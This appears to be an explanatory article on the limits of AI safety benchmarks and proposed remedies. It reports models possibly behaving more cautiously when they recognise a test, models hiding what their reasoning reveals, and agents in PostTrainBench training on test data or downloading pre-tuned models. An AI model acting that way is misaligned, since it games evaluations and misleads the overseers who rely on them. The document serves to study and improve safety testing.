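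Safety benchmarks can also give false reassurance. Users may soon notice the poor answers of a model whose capability score is too high, but a safety score that is too high may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. A developer interviewed by Li and colleagues feared that safety benchmarks could give the companies that build models "a false sense" of safety.

Safety tests also have to allow for adversaries. A defence that stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks scores 99%, but an attacker needs only one of the other ten. Ren and colleagues found that scores on older language tests made of misleading or altered text had correlations with capability of 0.46 to 0.82. For three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the correlations were −0.28 to −0.43. Larger models had therefore become better at handling misleading or altered text but not at resisting people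 who wanted harmful answers. These jailbreaks were transfer attacks, developed on other models and then reused, so they may understate what an attacker could do by adapting to the target.

Finally, a model may recognise a familiar test, as Gemini 3 Flash did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Recognition alone could raise a model's score on a safety test if it leads the model to behave more cautiously, whereas on a capability test the model must also remember or work out the answer. A model that refused every request in a safety test but only 80% of similar requests from users would get a perfect score. New questions in the same style might not reveal the difference, because the model could recognise the style. The audit does not show, however, that models behave more safely when they recognise a test.

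Researchers can look for such behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as long as the model doesn't hide it. Solanke describes CoT-Control, a benchmark that tests whether models can control what their reasoning reveals, and reports that current models still seem limited at this. PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which AI agents train other models, documents agents that trained on the test data or downloaded models that someone else had already tuned. PostTrainBench is a capability test, but agents could exploit a safety test in similar ways.

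### Remedies for safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability. The full 2026 comparison took about 1,050 GPU hours, but the team has published its data, so the maker of a new benchmark can now find this correlation with fairly little computation by running some of the same models and comparing the results. The maker should also check that the scores are stable by repeating the test, since noise can also produce a low correlation. A benchmark with a high correlation need not be discarded, but a company should not present a better score on it as evidence of a new safety technique unless it has compared models of similar capability.

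Developers could also test each concept in several formats and include at least one test of the opposite error. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and a free-response test is more convincing than agreement between two multiple-choice tests. If the tests disagree, separate scores are more informative than an average, because the tests may be measuring different aspects of the concept.

The people who label the answers may disagree as well. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another saw disagreement as a natural result of different values. Both can be right, since discussion can correct misunderstandings but may leave real differences of opinion, which a single "correct" label hides.

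Benchmarks also need retirement dates. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have version numbers and notices that warn users when a version is out of date, while benchmarks have no comparable system. A benchmark's makers could announce in advance a review date or a condition for retirement, such as the best model leading the median one by less than 5% of the score range, which is the 2026 team's threshold for saturation. A saturated safety test can still be useful as a minimum check because a future model might fail it, so it would make sense to stop using it to rank models but keep running it on new ones.

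Researchers can also tie tests more closely to how people use a model. Yu and colleagues built one such test around American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. They took the frequency of each problem from a national survey, based severity on a clinical scale and included conversations in which the risk emerges gradually. A language model graded the answers and agreed with an expert on 77% of a sample of 30.

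In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the team assumed that 59% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. This estimate could help a health authority decide where to act first, but it doesn't show which model is safer. Developers and regulators would need both the rate of inadequate answers and the estimated burden.

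Li and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks should be integrated with deployed systems. But outsiders usually can't see a company's user logs and feedback, so they can't repeat its tests or check how well a benchmark's questions match real use. A company could publish how often each kind of risky request occurs without releasing the conversations, and outside testers could then weight their results by those frequencies.
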